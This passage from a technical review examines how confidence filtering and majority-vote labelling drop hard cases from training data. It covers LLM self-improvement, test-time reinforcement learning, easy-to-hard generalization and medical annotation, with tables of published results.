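This is better evidence than the filtering experiments by Shi and colleagues that the mix of difficulty matters, because the sets are nearly the same size and the new solutions all reach the correct answer. But the effect was only about 1 point for the two stronger students. On the easy GSM8K problems, favouring hard questions lowered all four students' scores by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

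Adding just one correct solution for each missing hard question to the ordinary set made little difference on MATH. So a question can count as covered but still have too few examples for the student to learn much from it.

The extra sampling took about 150 million attempts. Later methods limit the number of attempts. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives every question two attempts, the unsolved ones ten more, and those still unsolved another hundred. But *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that when a question is much too hard for the number of attempts, the model almost never solves it, at any level of randomness in its answers. For example, if a model solves a question once in 10,000 attempts on average, 100 attempts have only about a 1% chance of success.

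Some recent projects drop unsolved questions on purpose. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to search the web, keeps only tasks that a model solves at least once but not every time in four attempts. This rule is meant to exclude trivial and impossible tasks. But if the model solves a task one time in ten, it will fail all four attempts about two-thirds of the time, and the task will be dropped. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) applies a similar rule with eight attempts to a set of counting problems. It keeps all 33 medium problems and 26 of the 33 easy ones, but only 14 of the 34 hard ones.

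A model given more attempts may also keep making the same mistake. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) describes a mathematics model that almost always solved about 40% of the questions in one dataset and almost never solved another 18%. On some questions that it usually failed, it gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Rejection sampling discards these answers because it checks them against the known result, but a filter based on agreement would keep them.

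### Self-improvement: the loss can compound

In self-improvement, a model learns from its own correct answers, and the improved model then writes the answers for the next round. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024) tested this on mathematics with four open models in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*. With eight attempts per question, the models found correct answers to 53% to 80% of the training questions. Up to 128 extra attempts at the hard questions raised that share to 81% to 92%.

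Higher coverage didn't always produce better students. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. The first row shows a model trained once on the dataset's own reference solutions, and the methods in the last two rows used these solutions as hints for questions the model usually failed.

| Training data | Training questions covered | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | all | 15.0% |
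| Own answers, 8 attempts | 68.6% | 11.7% |
| Own answers, up to 128 extra attempts at hard questions | 88.7% | 9.7% |
| Own answers, full solution as a hint | 99.8% | 14.2% |
| Own answers, first steps as a hint | 90.2% | 15.5% |

Showing the model only the first steps worked best, even though it covered fewer questions than showing the full solution. Ding and colleagues found that a model shown the full solution tended to skip steps, so some of the extra answers this produced may have been poor examples of reasoning.

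They also added a reference solution for every question on which all attempts had failed. This improved results for all four models at every number of attempts they tested. The added solutions also made the training sets larger, so the harder questions may not explain the whole improvement.

Ding and colleagues call the gradual disappearance of hard questions *tail narrowing*. They argue that it worsens with each round, but they don't report the mix of difficulty for each one. In *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025) tracked five rounds of training on mathematics problems for a model that reads both text and images. The original problems were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels, but in the data the model generated, about half were at level 1 and almost none were at level 5.

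Over the rounds, questions the model answered correctly on all four attempts took up a growing share of the data, while those it got right only once took up less. Some of this may be progress, because a question can move from the second group to the first as the model improves. More worryingly, answers to level 5 questions became 56.5% shorter, going from the longest of any level in the first round to the shortest by the fifth. This suggests the model was leaving out reasoning on the problems that needed it most.

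More attempts per question helped mainly at the start. After the first round, a model with 16 attempts was 3.9 points ahead of a model with four, but after the fifth round it was 0.4 points behind.

Guo and colleagues also tried repeating correct answers until every solved question appeared equally often. With eight attempts per question, this raised final accuracy on similar problems from 42.8% to 45.7%, the same accuracy they got by making more attempts at the hard questions. Giving extra weight to rare hard examples is safer here than with weak labels, because checking against known results has already identified the wrong answers.

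### Image classification: correct labels with low confidence

A classifier with only a few labelled images can label the rest itself and train on the labels (*pseudo-labels*) it is most confident in. FixMatch, an influential method from 2020, uses the same confidence cutoff for every class, typically 95%. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (2025) criticizes this rule for using little of the data early in training and for ignoring that some classes are harder to learn than others.

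The sky photographs described earlier show how much a 95% cutoff can discard. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, a classifier that started with 100 labelled images accepted 34.5% of its own labels, or about 3,400. One that started with 299 accepted 43.9%. At least 66% of the rejected labels were correct, so the first classifier discarded at least 4,200 correct labels, more than it kept in total. The hardest class, mixed cloud, lost a larger proportion of its images than average.

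*FlexMatch* (2021) addressed this problem by giving each class its own cutoff, according to *Learning Semantic-Aware Threshold for Multi-Label Image Recognition with Partial Labels* (2025). Classes that are harder for the model can then have lower cutoffs than easier ones. *Feedback-Driven Pseudo-Label Reliability Assessment* (2025) points out that lowering a shared cutoff instead lets in wrong labels for classes where the model is usually confident. Its own method starts each class's cutoff at the average confidence of the model's correct predictions for that class. For example, if those averages were 97% for clear sky and 80% for mixed cloud, those would be the starting cutoffs.

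Separate cutoffs for each class are limited by how well the classifier can tell the classes apart. If it mistakes an image of mixed cloud for clear sky, the filter applies the clear-sky cutoff to that image. The filter also still favours the easiest images within each class.

Lower cutoffs make sense when many of the rejected labels are correct, as they were for the sky photographs. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, 82% of the labels the filter rejected on hard questions were wrong, so lowering the cutoff for them would mostly add errors.

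### Majority votes: hard questions with wrong answers

*TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards every response that matches it. This method keeps hard questions, but the model benefits less from them.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small mathematics model's accuracy at each difficulty level of a 500-question MATH test, before and after this training.

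| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| After | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

The model started at almost the same accuracy on levels 1 and 5, but gained 69 points on level 1 and only 25 on level 5. *TTRL* attributes the weaker results on hard questions to a lack of prior knowledge. Without that knowledge, the majority answer is wrong more often. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, cites a study in which the majority answer was wrong on 26% of the MATH test but 73% of the 2024 AIME competition problems.

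Collecting more votes doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors caused by too few votes from errors caused by the model preferring a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 40% of the time. The majority answer from 5 votes will be wrong 68% of the time, and from 65 votes about 95%. Such an error generally can't be detected without outside information, because a wrong answer can win by a large margin.

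Training then strengthens whichever answer is ahead. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the leading answer has probability p, each update pushes it towards

p × c ÷ (p × c + 1 − p)

where c is greater than 1 and depends on the training settings. If c is 2 and each update reaches its target, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence instead of agreement. In 22 cases the model only became surer of its first preference, right or wrong.

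The early lead is hard to reverse. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models on multiple-choice exam questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer overtook the leading one on any of them. When two answers start out almost equally likely, chance in the first few samples can determine which one wins, so a model can lose a correct answer that it was close to preferring.

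Average accuracy can hide these losses. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem separately in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 43.9% to 52.1% on the MATH test, yet the researchers classed 53.8% of the problems as degraded and only 0.2% as newly learned. Since its final accuracy was 52.1%, the model must still solve some of the degraded problems part of the time. For Qwen3-4B, a stronger model, only 0.8% of the problems were classed as degraded. Wrong answers displaced correct ones faster on harder benchmarks.

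### When wrong votes cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that majority-vote training can also help with hard problems whose majority answer is wrong. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 level 5 problems in their test. After 20 updates on other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as chance variation in the votes would produce.

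Their explanation is that each update combines hundreds of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors in the labels are unrelated, their effects cancel out. Reversing 20% of correct rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. When the researchers instead chose which rewards to reverse by response length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell from 1 to 0.29. Burns and colleagues saw the same contrast between random and patterned errors in weak labels.

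Training on correct labels still worked better than training on the model's own votes. It raised majority-vote accuracy on the whole MATH test from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on the votes raised it to 77.2%.

Wilson and colleagues tested their model on problems it hadn't trained on, while Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the test problems themselves. This probably explains much of the difference between their results, because repeated training lets the errors on a question build up. An experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a model on 32 problems, nearly all with wrong majority answers. The model settled on the wrong answers to those problems, yet it improved on two other sets of competition problems.

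Longer training on larger sets carries a different risk. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, but with 512 or more, the model's answers eventually became more consistent but less accurate. Even with the most stable settings, this happened after about 1,000 steps. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that models that were confident at the start never collapsed, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the amount of training.

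Wrong labels seem to be the main cause of the collapse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that training became stable when the researchers left out the questions whose majority answer was wrong. Identifying those questions requires the true answers, and leaving them out removes many of the hard questions. Supplying correct labels would keep the hard questions in training. *Checking the Checkers* reports that buying labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

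## When can a student learn hard cases it was never shown?

Losing the hard cases does harm only if the student can't work them out from the easy ones. Researchers use the term *easy-to-hard generalization* for success on hard cases after training only on easy ones. One theory gives conditions that guarantee it, at least for simple classification tasks. Experimental results differ on how well it works, mostly because the experiments differ in how they define hard cases, how big a jump in difficulty they test, and whether the student already had the skill.

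### Covered and uncovered cases

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) study a supervisor that labels some cases and leaves others blank. The labeled cases form the covered region and the rest form the uncovered region. Cases discarded by a confidence filter fall in the uncovered region.

In the main example, the supervisor labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible", and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can reproduce every label by learning those two words, but it has no basis for judging a review that contains neither. A student built on a pretrained language model can do better, because that model represents "incredible" and "wonderful" in similar ways. What the student learns from reviews containing "incredible" therefore also affects its answers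 on reviews containing "wonderful".

The theory links each case to its neighbours, which are similar cases such as paraphrases. A student is *robust* on a case if it gives the same answer to that case and all its neighbours. *Expansion* measures how strongly the uncovered cases connect to the covered ones. If expansion is 0.5, the neighbours of any group that makes up 20% of the uncovered cases must include at least 10% of the correctly labeled covered cases. This has to hold only for groups that the student might get wrong together and that meet a minimum size, q.

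### The bound on hidden mistakes

Suppose the student is robust on every uncovered case and gets a share u of them wrong. With expansion c, at least a share cu of the correctly labeled covered cases are neighbours of those mistakes. Because the student is robust, it repeats its mistakes on these neighbours and so disagrees with their correct labels.

The theorem also assumes that the uncovered cases the student gets right connect to the wrongly labeled covered cases at the same rate. There the student gives the right answer and disagrees with labels that are wrong. If α is the share of covered labels that are wrong, and d is the share of covered cases on which the student disagrees with the weak label, then

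d ≥ (1 − α)cu + αc(1 − u)

Solving for u gives the main term of the bound:

u ≤ (d − cα) ÷ (c(1 − 2α))

So a student can't make many mistakes on the uncovered cases without also contradicting many of the labels it trained on. The full theorem allows for imperfect robustness. If r is the share of uncovered cases on which the student isn't robust, then

error on uncovered cases ≤ (1 + α ÷ (1 − 2α)) × r + the larger of q and the main term

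This holds only if d + r is less than c(1 − q − α). It applies to each true answer separately, for instance to positive reviews and then to negative ones.

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 8% of the labels, it is robust everywhere, and q is negligible.

| Expansion | Highest possible error on uncovered cases |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.2 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 88% |

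With an expansion of 0.5, the theorem guarantees that the student does well on cases it never saw. With 0.1, the bound is nearly useless and barely applies, because its condition requires 8% to be less than 9%. If the student were non-robust on as little as 1% of the uncovered cases, the theorem would guarantee nothing, though the student might still do well on them.

A simpler version of the theorem needs connections only to the correctly labeled cases. Its bound is looser, at 18% when expansion is 0.5 and 89% when expansion is 0.1.

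### Why a strict filter can weaken the connections

The effect of filtering on this bound isn't obvious. In the conference version of the paper, Lang and colleagues point out that a larger covered region gives each uncovered case more possible neighbours, but that labelling more cases may make the labels less accurate. They don't derive a general rule, because in practice they see no consistent trade-off between coverage and performance.

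A filter can improve the labels and still make the guarantee worse. Suppose a stricter cutoff cuts the error rate from 10% to 5% and the student's disagreement from 8% to 4%, but lowers expansion from 0.5 to 0.1. The bound then rises from 8% to 39%.

A confidence filter is especially likely to cut the connections between covered and uncovered cases, because it removes similar cases together. A supervisor that is unsure about a hard problem will usually be unsure about a paraphrase of it too, so the filter removes both. A random filter that removed the same number of cases would probably keep some of the paraphrases. Suppose 15% of the uncovered cases have no covered neighbours, and the student could plausibly get all of them wrong. The theorem then can't guarantee an error rate below 15% on the uncovered cases, however good the remaining labels are. Shi and colleagues use this theory to explain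 why their students got worse under strict cutoffs.

The bound also applies only to the average error over the uncovered region. A stricter filter moves some fairly easy cases into that region, so the average error there could fall even if the student does no better on the hardest cases.

The theory connects cases that share the same right answer. This suits film reviews, where there are only two answers, but it suits mathematics less well, because an easy and a hard algebra problem may need the same method and still have different answers. The theory fits mathematics more naturally if the student judges whether a proposed solution is right, since that task also has only two answers.

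### A test on film reviews

Lang and colleagues estimated expansion for the two-word supervisor. Their student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained sentence model, and they used paraphrases written by language models as neighbours. The actual errors in the table are the worst of five training runs.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels that were wrong | 11% | 33% |
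| Student's disagreement with weak labels | 12% | 29% |
| Expansion to correctly labeled reviews | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Expansion to wrongly labeled reviews | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Bound on error for uncovered reviews | 37% | 33% |
| Actual error on uncovered reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student did much better than guessing on reviews that the supervisor couldn't label, and both errors were within the bounds. But the bounds are estimates, because expansion depends on the worst-connected group of cases, and finding that group exactly is computationally infeasible. The researchers searched for it by training many students. If they missed a worse group, the true bounds are higher.

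The uncovered reviews were also not necessarily hard. Most just happened to contain neither word, and a student might find many of them as easy as the covered ones. The experiment is good evidence that a student can learn unlabeled cases, but it doesn't test whether the student can learn harder ones.

### Two limits on better labels

If the student can't learn the hard cases from the easy ones, one response is to have it relabel the hard ones. In one such method, label refinement, the student reads some of the weak supervisor's answers as examples and then writes new labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that this method can leave an error that more data won't remove.

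The researchers assume that the strong model already has the right behaviour among several, and must infer from the weak answers which one to use. Suppose the right behaviour is to show full working, and the strong model infers this 90% of the time. Then 10% of its new labels follow the wrong behaviour, however many questions it relabels. Training directly on the weak labels also leaves a permanent error. A statistical procedure that corrects for the confusion between behaviours would avoid this error, but the researchers say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

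This result is discouraging because the assumptions are generous. The strong model doesn't have to learn anything new, and it still ends up with some wrong labels. However, the proof covers particular methods under a particular model of the data, and it doesn't deal specifically with filtering or hard cases.

The other limit is that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how well its student will do, as *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 (better than its supervisors) with one set and 6 (worse) with the other.

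This follows from the point made earlier that students inherit only the errors they can represent. For the simplest kind of student in the paper,

student's error = error with correct labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

The figures above could arise if the student would have an error of 2 even with correct labels, and the supervisor's error of 5 has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6.

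A rise in label accuracy from filtering may therefore be worth less than it appears. A filter could remove mostly errors that the student would have ignored anyway, and lose the hard cases along with them. The paper also shows that unlabeled data can't always reveal which supervisor is better for a student. It constructs two situations that look identical without ground-truth labels, but training on the same supervisor's labels helps the student in one and hurts it in the other. These proofs cover linear learning with squared error, so they apply only loosely to fine-tuning a large language model.

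### Early experiments favoured easy data

Two studies from 2024 found that students lost little when their training data contained no hard examples. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They gave a model either easy or hard examples, always with correct answers, and tested it on hard questions. Their measure is similar to the performance gap recovered, but it starts from the untrained model instead of the supervisor:

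supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) ÷ (hard − untrained)

All three terms are scores on hard questions. For example, if a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap.

With Llama 2 70B, easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gain from training on hard ones. The model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt in the main experiments, and trained on only 160 in the others. But these percentages can make small gains look large. If training on hard examples raised the score only from 50% to 52%, easy examples would recover 80% of that gain by adding 1.6 points.

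Hase and colleagues also tested a situation much closer to filtering, in which hard examples were mislabeled twice as often as easy ones. On college science and mathematics questions, training on easy examples gave better results once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. This directly supports using a confidence filter, because removing the hard examples improved performance on hard questions. A weak supervisor's labels for hard cases are often wrong much more than 20% of the time.

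In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues ran a similar test with competition mathematics. They trained models on worked solutions to MATH problems, either from all five difficulty levels or only from levels 1 to 3. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on a 500-question test covering all levels.

| Model and source of solutions | Trained on all levels | Trained on levels 1 to 3 |
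|---|---|---|
| 7B, GPT-4 | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| 34B, GPT-4 | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| 7B, ChatGPT | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| 34B, ChatGPT | 35.4 | 32.2 |

Leaving out the two hardest levels (4 and 5), which contain more than half of the problems, lowered the score by at most 3.2 points, or 16 questions. The drop may have been larger on hard problems. If the whole drop came from levels 4 and 5, it would be about 6 points on those levels.

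The paper's more important result is that evaluators can be useful on problems harder than any they trained on. Sun and colleagues trained an evaluator on easy problems, then used it to score attempts at hard ones. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 52.5% of the test problems when the evaluator helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each. Using the evaluator as a reward in reinforcement learning brought a 7-billion-parameter model to 34.0%, better than training on the solutions or final answers for all difficulty levels. This reinforcement learning included the hard problems without their answers, so it would be impossible if a filter discarded the questions along with the labels.

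### Later experiments found a shorter reach

Kordi and colleagues reached a much less optimistic conclusion in 2025, using the ten difficulty groups described earlier. They rated difficulty with a standard formula from educational testing, which gives the chance that a model of ability θ solves a question of difficulty β:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(β − θ))

Fitting a formula to the results of thousands of models gives a difficulty for every question. Under this formula, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question that matches its ability and about a 12% chance of correctly answering one that is two units harder.

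On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, a Qwen model trained on the easiest tenth improved on questions of similar difficulty, but the benefit faded quickly and results were poor in the harder half. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones. Results also varied by dataset. Training made almost no difference on grade-school science at any difficulty level, while on school mathematics the Qwen models generalized moderately well and the Llama models mostly didn't.

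Some of the losses may have little to do with difficulty. When the researchers trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model did worse than before training, so the researchers switched to correct solutions that the models had written. This suggests that training on unfamiliar solutions can hurt performance at any difficulty level. The training sets were also small, with about 76 to 1,200 questions in each group.

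The evidence for training on hard examples is stronger in reinforcement learning. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) compared training on easy, medium, hard and random examples. Training on the tenth of examples that the starting model failed most often produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3% to 15% for easy examples. Only the models trained on hard examples improved meaningfully on the 2025 AIME.

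Their explanation comes from the training method, GRPO, in which a model attempts each question several times and learns from the differences between its better and worse attempts. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight attempts, a question that the model solves half the time gives a mix of successes and failures in 99% of cases. This falls to 34% at a success rate of 95%, and to 8% at a success rate of 1%. So the useful examples are hard questions that the model still sometimes solves, which fits the earlier finding that small models learned more when researchers removed the hardest MATH problems.

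These experiments rewarded correct answers, but a weak supervisor would often give wrong answers to the same questions. The result shows how much correct labels for hard cases could help a student, but not that keeping the weak supervisor's labels would help.

Examples can also be too hard for the student. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studied four models trained on a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of answers. Including the most difficult pairs lowered the models' win rate by 9.4%. The paper identified difficult pairs by their high loss, meaning that a model predicted the preferred answer badly. Some of these pairs may simply have had wrong labels, which is the usual problem with selecting by loss.

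### Why the experiments disagree

The studies measured difficulty in different ways and used different kinds of training.

| Study | How it measured difficulty | Kind of training | Which data worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Mostly human ratings, also model loss | A few examples in the prompt, or 160 in training | Easy, almost as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | Human ratings | Worked solutions | Easy, almost as good as all levels |
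| Kordi and colleagues | Results of thousands of models | Correct answers and solutions | Similar in difficulty to the test |
| Pikus and colleagues | Failures of the starting model | Reinforcement learning | The hardest tenth |
| *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* | Model loss | Human preferences | All but the most difficult |

Kordi and colleagues argue that human ratings of difficulty made earlier results look too good. In their example, two models with more than 70 billion parameters got a third-grade question wrong. It was about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. That question was in the hardest group, while an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam was in the easiest. If a training set that people consider easy contains many questions that are hard for models, success on hard questions is less surprising.

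This can explain only part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues also measured difficulty by the loss of smaller models, to imitate a supervisor that can't label the hard cases, and they report that easy data still worked well. Loss is closer than school grade to what a confidence filter uses. However, they compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%, so many of these questions were less extreme than those in the outer groups that Kordi and colleagues used.

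The size of the jump in difficulty explains more, and the two sides largely agree on this. When Hase and colleagues tested models on college questions, training on eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Sun and colleagues tested a smaller jump, from levels 1 to 3 of a benchmark to levels 4 and 5, and lost little. Kordi and colleagues found the best results between neighbouring difficulty groups. A filter that removes only the hardest tenth of cases therefore leaves the student a much smaller jump than one that keeps only the easiest tenth.

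Probably the most important difference is whether training teaches the student a new skill or brings out one it already has. Ten examples of school science can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues conclude that their examples mostly brought out knowledge from pretraining. They also tried trivial examples in the same format as the test and got different results, so they don't think the model was only learning how to present its answers.

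The models in the experiments by Kordi and colleagues had already been trained to follow instructions. That training had probably brought out much of their ability, so a few hundred easy questions could add less. The results from Sun and colleagues in the table above show a related pattern. Leaving out hard problems lowered performance by less than 1 point with the GPT-4 solutions, which they consider lower in quality, and by up to 3.2 points with the ChatGPT solutions. They suspect that a model learns only the format of the task from poor solutions, but learns how to solve the problems from good ones. If so, hard examples matter more when a model has more to learn from the training.

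This distinction also helps explain why Uzunoğlu and colleagues got surprisingly good results from easy, filtered mathematics problems, since their students' pretraining data probably included plenty of harder mathematics. It explains their chess results less well, because those students couldn't solve any puzzles before training.

A student that lacks a skill needs examples close to the limit of what it can do, and a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to that limit. The student may solve half the time a problem that the supervisor almost never solves, and problems with that success rate give reinforcement learning the most signal. The filter would remove that problem along with others that neither model can solve.

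Benchmark results can't fully show how much of this ability is real. Hase and colleagues could test only questions that people had already answered reliably, and they couldn't check whether those questions were in the models' pretraining data. A model that memorized the answer to a hard question can score the same as one that learned to solve it from easy examples, but memorization wouldn't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

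## Are the discarded cases the ones where mistakes cost most?

Sometimes they are, but mistakes on hard cases aren't always the most harmful. A confidence filter removes cases that are hard for the supervisor, while the harm from a mistake depends on what people do with the answer. A heart attack with textbook symptoms is easy to recognize but dangerous to miss, and no one is hurt by a wrong answer to a chess puzzle, however difficult. Anyone who argues that filtering is dangerous in a particular field has to show that the hard cases there are also the ones where mistakes do serious harm.

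### Grave cases are often easy

Doctors diagnose many grave emergency conditions correctly most of the time. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* covers older Americans admitted to hospital with ten high-risk conditions. It estimates that 3.2% of cases may have involved a diagnostic error in the nine days before admission. The rate was 5% or less for eight of the conditions, but higher for meningitis and spinal abscess, an infection near the spinal cord. Figures cited in *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* vary much more, from 2.2% of heart attacks missed to 62.1% of spinal abscesses. The two sources probably count errors differently, but both suggest that a filter would keep most heart attack cases and lose many spinal abscess cases.

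Experts may even agree more when the stakes are higher. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, researchers built a separate classifier from the labels of each of 11 intensive-care specialists. On outside data, the classifiers' average agreement was only 0.255 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, presumably because the specialists had judged cases differently. But the specialists seemed to agree more on critical matters such as predicting death.

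Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found almost no link between the stakes of a case and whether physicians disagreed about it. In this dataset, physicians judge whether a chatbot's answer to a health question meets a given standard. They disagreed on 22.5% of all cases and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals.

### Counting the cost

The way to combine difficulty and stakes is to calculate the *expected loss*, the average cost of errors per case:

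expected loss = Σ (share of cases × cost of an error × error rate)

A student model's expected cost is a sum over the different kinds of case. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the cases the student will handle are routine and an error on one costs 1 unit, while the other 5% are hard and an error on one costs 100. Suppose also that filtering the training labels makes the student better at routine cases and slightly worse at hard ones.

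| | All labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on routine cases | 85% | 92% |
| Accuracy on hard cases | 50% | 45% |
| Average accuracy | 83% | 90% |
| Loss from routine cases | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Loss from hard cases | 2.50 | 2.75 |
| Expected loss | 2.64 | 2.83 |

The student trained on filtered labels makes 38% fewer errors but does 7% more harm. With these accuracies, filtering reduces harm only if an error on a hard case is less than about 27 times as harmful as one on a routine case. If it is 100 times as harmful, a drop of 1.3 points in accuracy on hard cases cancels the benefit of filtering.

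An ordinary test would probably miss a drop that small, since a random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about 50 hard ones. A guarantee on the average label error wouldn't help, because the average gives every error the same weight.

The example assumes that filtering makes the student worse at hard cases. Experiments by Hase and colleagues with mislabeled hard examples showed that this doesn't always happen. If filtering improves accuracy on both easy and hard cases, it reduces the expected loss no matter how harmful the errors are.

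### Medical data without the disputed cases

When people supply the labels, researchers usually filter cases by asking several experts about each one and keeping only those where enough experts give the same answer.

Filtering can remove most of the data. For *Automated Diagnosis of Otitis Media*, a study of middle-ear disease in children, three experts examined 826 photographs of eardrums. The researchers kept only the 181 on which all three gave the same diagnosis with a confidence above 60 out of 100.

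Sandström, Myburgh and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Screen for Otitis Media*, required only three of five experts to agree on a diagnosis. Of 347 ears, 36 had no majority answer, and for another 38 the majority said the images didn't allow a diagnosis. The researchers trained a neural network on three-quarters of the remaining 273 images. Its best version classified all the others correctly, but there were only about 68 of them, and the test excluded the 21% of ears without a majority diagnosis.

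Lung scans show how much the exclusion rule can affect reported accuracy. In LIDC, a public collection of scans, up to four radiologists rated each lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer, from 1 (most likely benign) to 5 (most likely malignant). Researchers usually discard nodules with a combined rating of 3, which means indeterminate. *The Pitfalls of Sample Selection* (Baltatzis, Bintsi and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of combining the ratings. If four radiologists rate a nodule 2, 3, 3 and 3, the median is 3, so the median rule discards it. The mean is 2.75, so the mean rule keeps it as benign. On the same scans, the median rule left 733 nodules and the mean rule left 1,010.

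They then trained and tested several models on another team's median selection and on their own mean selection.

| | Median rule | Mean rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from nodule size alone | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy of the best model | 90.9% | 84.4% |
| Malignant nodules the best model found | 89% to 91% | 77% |

The range in the last row covers two models that tied for best. The best model missed about 10% of the malignant nodules in the easier selection and 23% in the harder one, and a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm. Two refinements together raised a simple model's accuracy by 5 points on the easier selection but lowered it slightly on the harder one.

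These results show that excluding disputed cases can raise reported accuracy. They don't show that it makes a model worse at those cases, because each model was tested on cases selected the same way as its training cases. The selections also differ in other ways. The label "malignant" reflects radiologists' judgment, since few of the nodules had a biopsy result.

Researchers still exclude indeterminate nodules. Narayanan (2026) did so with the same scans in *Evaluating Multi-Task Morphological Concept Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Assessment*, but cautions that excluding them shouldn't be seen as improving clinical reliability, since doctors still have to deal with such nodules.

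### Which patients disappear

Keeping only the cases that labelers agree on can remove nearly everyone with a condition from the training data. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 chest X-rays, each labeled by five radiologists, and its figures show what would remain if a filter kept only unanimous labels.

| Finding | X-rays with the finding | Of these, kept | X-rays without it | Of these, kept |
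|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 6 (4%) | 349 | 156 (45%) |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 142 (54%) | 236 | 127 (54%) |

The filter would remove 96% of the enlarged hearts but just over half of the healthy ones. A program that always answered "not enlarged" would be 96% accurate on the images that remained, compared with 91% for Gemini 3. For lung opacity, a hazy or white area on the image, the filter wouldn't change the share of images that show the condition. An average over several conditions could hide this difference, so researchers need to check each condition separately.

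The bias can also go the other way. *Machine learning methods for automated classification of tumors* used thyroid samples that 24 pathologists had classified. Only 27 samples had at least 80% agreement, and 25 of those were of the type with cancer-like cell nuclei.

Losing mild or borderline cases from training may do little harm. *AI-Based CXR First Reading* reports that a commercial program for reading chest X-rays did worse in everyday clinical use than on a local test set. The drop was associated with a larger number of findings that experts considered clinically insignificant, including mild heart enlargement, so errors on those cases may have had little effect on patients.

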